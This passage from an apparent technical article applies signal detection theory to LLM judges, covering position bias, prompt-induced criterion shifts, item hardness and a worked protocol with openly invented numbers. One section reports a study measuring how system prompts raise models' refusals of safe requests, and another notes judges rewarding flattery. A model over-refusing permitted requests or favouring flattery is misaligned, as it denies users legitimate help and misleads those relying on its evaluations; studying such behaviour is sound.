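| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 0 |

With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B made fewer wrong choices and declared more ties, as expected from a higher criterion. But its correct choices fell from 87% to 46% in one presentation order and only from 78% to 72% in the other, so the prompt did more than raise the criterion equally for both orders. Qwen3.6-35B made more wrong choices and declared more ties with the strict prompt.

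Which prompt is better depends on the penalty for each kind of error. If an invalid answer is penalized as much as a wrong one, the strict prompt is better for Qwen2.5-32B when the penalty for a tie is less than about a quarter of the penalty for a wrong choice. For Qwen3.6-35B, the neutral prompt is better whatever the penalty for a tie. Neither judge chose a winner in any of 102 comparisons of an answer with itself, under either prompt, so all four combinations of judge and prompt would have passed a test that used only duplicates.

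A judge can avoid false preferences and still discriminate well. In a third experiment, newer judges compared short programs that the researchers had run on all 51,960 permitted inputs to establish which were correct. Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b declared a tie for all 96 pairs of correct programs with different code, in both orders. They chose a correct program over a faulty one at least 95% of the time, even under the strict prompt. Both judges thus ignored a nuisance change while still noticing a relevant one. The programs were simple and came from eight templates, so the result may not carry over to harder code.

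### Position and close calls

Many pairwise tests do not allow ties, so a judge has to pick one option even when it has no preference. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. With ties forbidden, the share of pairs in which a judge chose the same position both times ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). A judge choosing at random would do so in 50% of pairs, so this rate alone does not show whether a judge favors one position or is undecided between the summaries.

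Another common measure is how far the first answer's share of wins departs from one half. Across the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), this departure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and frontier models generally did better. This measure has the opposite weakness, because a judge that favours the first answer in half of the pairs and the second in the other half scores zero.

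*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) reports both kinds of figure for six judges and sorts the pairs by how far apart people had rated the texts. When choosing which of two school texts was easier to understand, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after the order was swapped in 66% of pairs in the quarter with the closest ratings and 96% in the quarter with ratings furthest apart. When its verdict changed, it had picked the text shown first 97% of the time, compared with 3% on student essays. A position correction estimated on one kind of text could therefore make the bias worse on another, whereas judging every pair in both orders works for either.

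Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm, since the Bradley-Terry model treats such pairs as near coin tosses. Across their judges and texts, consistency on the farthest pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well a judge reproduced the human ranking. Overall consistency correlated at 0.56, which was not statistically significant with only 12 data points. This is a good defence of judges that rank many items using both orders, but it does not help an evaluator that sees each pair once and whose choice trains another system. If the answers were equally good, Llama-3.1-8B would reward position almost every time.

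### Criterion and discriminability in other tasks

Researchers have applied the same analysis to other decisions that language models make. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treated refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. They tested 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Prompts that stressed refusal lowered the criterion in all 13 models compared with prompts that stressed answering, from an average of 0.55 to 0.30. The kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in criterion that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% for discriminability. How well a system told safe requests from unsafe ones depended mostly on which model it was. (The three frontier models saw only 28 to 30 requests each, so their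 individual results are imprecise.)

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models and their further-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The prompt stated what share of the texts were AI-written. Raising that share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14, in no consistent direction. Reversing the order of the two answer options moved the criterion by 0.78. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a developer who edits a judge's prompt has to measure it again.

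Some of this shift is reasonable, because anyone who learns that most texts are AI-written should need less evidence to call a text AI-written. But five of the six further-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as an ideal observer would. A judge told that most replies contain errors may likewise start to report errors that aren't there.

Laubrock also found failures that no criterion could explain. After further training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, so the human articles tended to look more AI-written to it than the AI ones did. Moving a criterion changes how often an observer gives each answer, but it cannot reverse the order of the evidence, so a stricter prompt would not fix such a judge. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations separated the same articles with a median d′ of 2.66, which shows that the models contained information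 their answers used badly. Showing the models 16 labelled examples raised d′ in most conditions, though some stayed below zero.

In Cacioli's experiment, changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, changed both its ability to discriminate and its criterion, rather than the criterion alone. This was partly because a model gives different answers at different temperatures.

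### Items that are hard for people and for judges

If judges struggled with the same items as people, a developer could predict where a judge would fail from the items people find hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* with 1,600 news summaries. Eight people and 17 open-weight judges had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

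The researchers first fitted a model that predicts each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the aspect rated, because a summary with a low rating can still be easy to judge. They defined an item's hardness as the average distance between its actual and predicted ratings. An item is therefore hard when raters disagree in ways the model cannot predict.

People and judges agreed moderately about quality, with a correlation of 0.37. For hardness, the correlation over 6,400 combinations of summary and aspect was only 0.15. Restricting the comparison to expert raters and the larger judges raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the one for hardness at 0.09. Some of the mismatch must be noise, since each human hardness value rests on at most eight ratings, and the largest judge had only 14 billion parameters. But noise would not produce the clear pattern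 across aspects:

| Aspect | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

"Hard" here means above the group's own median. Judges had relatively more trouble than people checking a summary against its source, and relatively less trouble rating the summary's coherence.

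Two texts of nearly equal quality are hard for anyone to rank, which may explain why Brocai and Becker conclude that people and judges find the same pairs hard. Their conclusion seems to conflict with these results, but Cong and colleagues had already removed the effect of quality. The remaining difficulty depends on the kind of judgment, so a developer has to measure a judge separately on each kind of edit that matters. A good average can hide poor performance on one kind of judgment. When Usami and colleagues ran a version of Qwen3.5-35B on 485 further pairs, it agreed with the benchmark 80% of the time under the strict prompt, but only 38% of the time on questions about following precise instructions.

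### A protocol for one text evaluator

No published study seems to have made the whole comparison for a text evaluator, so this example uses invented numbers. A ferry company uses an LLM judge to compare pairs of chatbot replies, and the judge may choose either reply or declare a tie. The developer collects 40 correct replies, each about 300 words long, with ten departure times and five conditions, such as a check-in deadline.

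The developer chooses four kinds of edit: wrong departure times, omitted conditions, words with two letters swapped, and added flattery. Each kind comes in five strengths. For departure times, these are one, two, three, five and eight wrong times. Independent readers check that stronger versions contain more of the edit and that nothing else has changed. The developer ends up with 800 edited pairs and adds 200 identical ones.

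People and the judge get the same pairs and the same timetable, and both are asked whether either reply is more useful to a traveller. The pairs appear in random order so that no observer can adopt a different criterion for each kind of edit. The judge sees every pair with the replies in both orders. Three readers see each pair, with the order of the replies varied between them. This gives 120 human answers for each kind and strength of edit, and a standard error of at most 4.6 percentage points. Edits of the same reply are not independent, so the developer calculates the final uncertainty by resampling whole replies. The developer also records which reply each observer chose, since a judge can notice an edit and prefer the faulty version.

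At temperature zero, a judge may give the same verdict to almost every pair. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) get a graded response by reading the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible verdict words. Those probabilities can reveal a weak preference that the verdict does not show.

A judge may also prefer one answer word. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, then reversed the question and asked whether it was a mistake. Once the answers are recoded as for or against using the tool, a reluctance to act shifts the criterion in the same direction under both wordings, while a preference for the word "No" shifts it in opposite directions. The average of the two measured criteria is therefore the real criterion, and half their difference is the preference for the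 word. For three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, most of what looked like caution was a preference for "No". The ferry company's developer can run the same check by asking, on some trials, whether the two replies are equally useful.

The next step is to fit a psychometric function to each observer's answers. Dong and colleagues used the slope of such a curve as sensitivity and its 50% point as the criterion. Liang and Acuna (2019), in *Artificial mental phenomena*, had used the 50% point in a similar way to measure gender bias in a language system. Here the 50% point would mix up sensitivity with readiness to answer, so the developer uses the identical pairs to separate them:

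H(x) = Φ((x/τ)ˢ − λ).

The model is H(x) = Φ((x/τ)ˢ − λ), where H(x) is the share of pairs with an edit of strength x in which the observer prefers either reply, Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and λ is the observer's criterion for choosing. Identical pairs have x = 0, so λ = −z(F), where F is the share of identical pairs in which the observer still prefers one reply and z is the inverse of Φ. The term (x/τ)ˢ is discriminability. It equals 1 at the threshold τ, and a larger slope s makes it grow faster beyond τ. The developer compares λ instead of the usual bias measure c because c is measured from a midpoint that moves as the edit gets stronger.

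Suppose people choose a winner in 20% of identical pairs (λ = 0.84) and the judge does so in 70% (λ = −0.52). The fitted curves give these results, all invented:

| Edit | People: τ, s | Judge: τ, s | Relevant? | Verdict on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong times, out of ten | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | Yes | Not sensitive enough |
| Omitted conditions, out of five | 3, 2 | 3, 0.5 | Yes | Not sensitive enough |
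| Words with swapped letters | 6, 1 | 7, 1 | No | Acceptable |
| Flattering sentences | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | No | Too sensitive |

The judge's thresholds are close to people's in three rows, but it passes in only one of them. It tolerates about as many swapped letters as readers do, which is acceptable for travel advice. It also responds to flattery as readily as they do, which is a failure because flattery does not make the advice more useful. For omitted conditions, the thresholds are equal but the slopes differ. When one condition is missing, d′ is 0.6 for the judge and 0.1 for people, and when all five are missing, it is 1.3 for the judge and 2.8 for people. Neither the judge nor people detect a single omission well enough if overlooking one deadline can make a traveller miss the ferry.

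The judge is worse than people at detecting wrong times, but the raw answers would have suggested the opposite. With one wrong time in the reply, the judge reports a difference in 80% of pairs and people do in 56%, yet its d′ is a third of theirs. If the developer wrote a stricter prompt that cut the judge's false alarms to 20% and left its discrimination unchanged, it would report a difference in only 31% of these pairs.

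Matching human sensitivity would not be enough here either. An evaluator needs a d′ of 3.3 to report a difference in 95% of pairs with one wrong time and only 5% of identical pairs, and people's d′ is only 1. The developer should leave departure times to a program that checks them against the timetable, and train the judge to ignore flattery and notice omitted conditions. After that, the developer should adjust the judge's criterion and then repeat the test with new replies.
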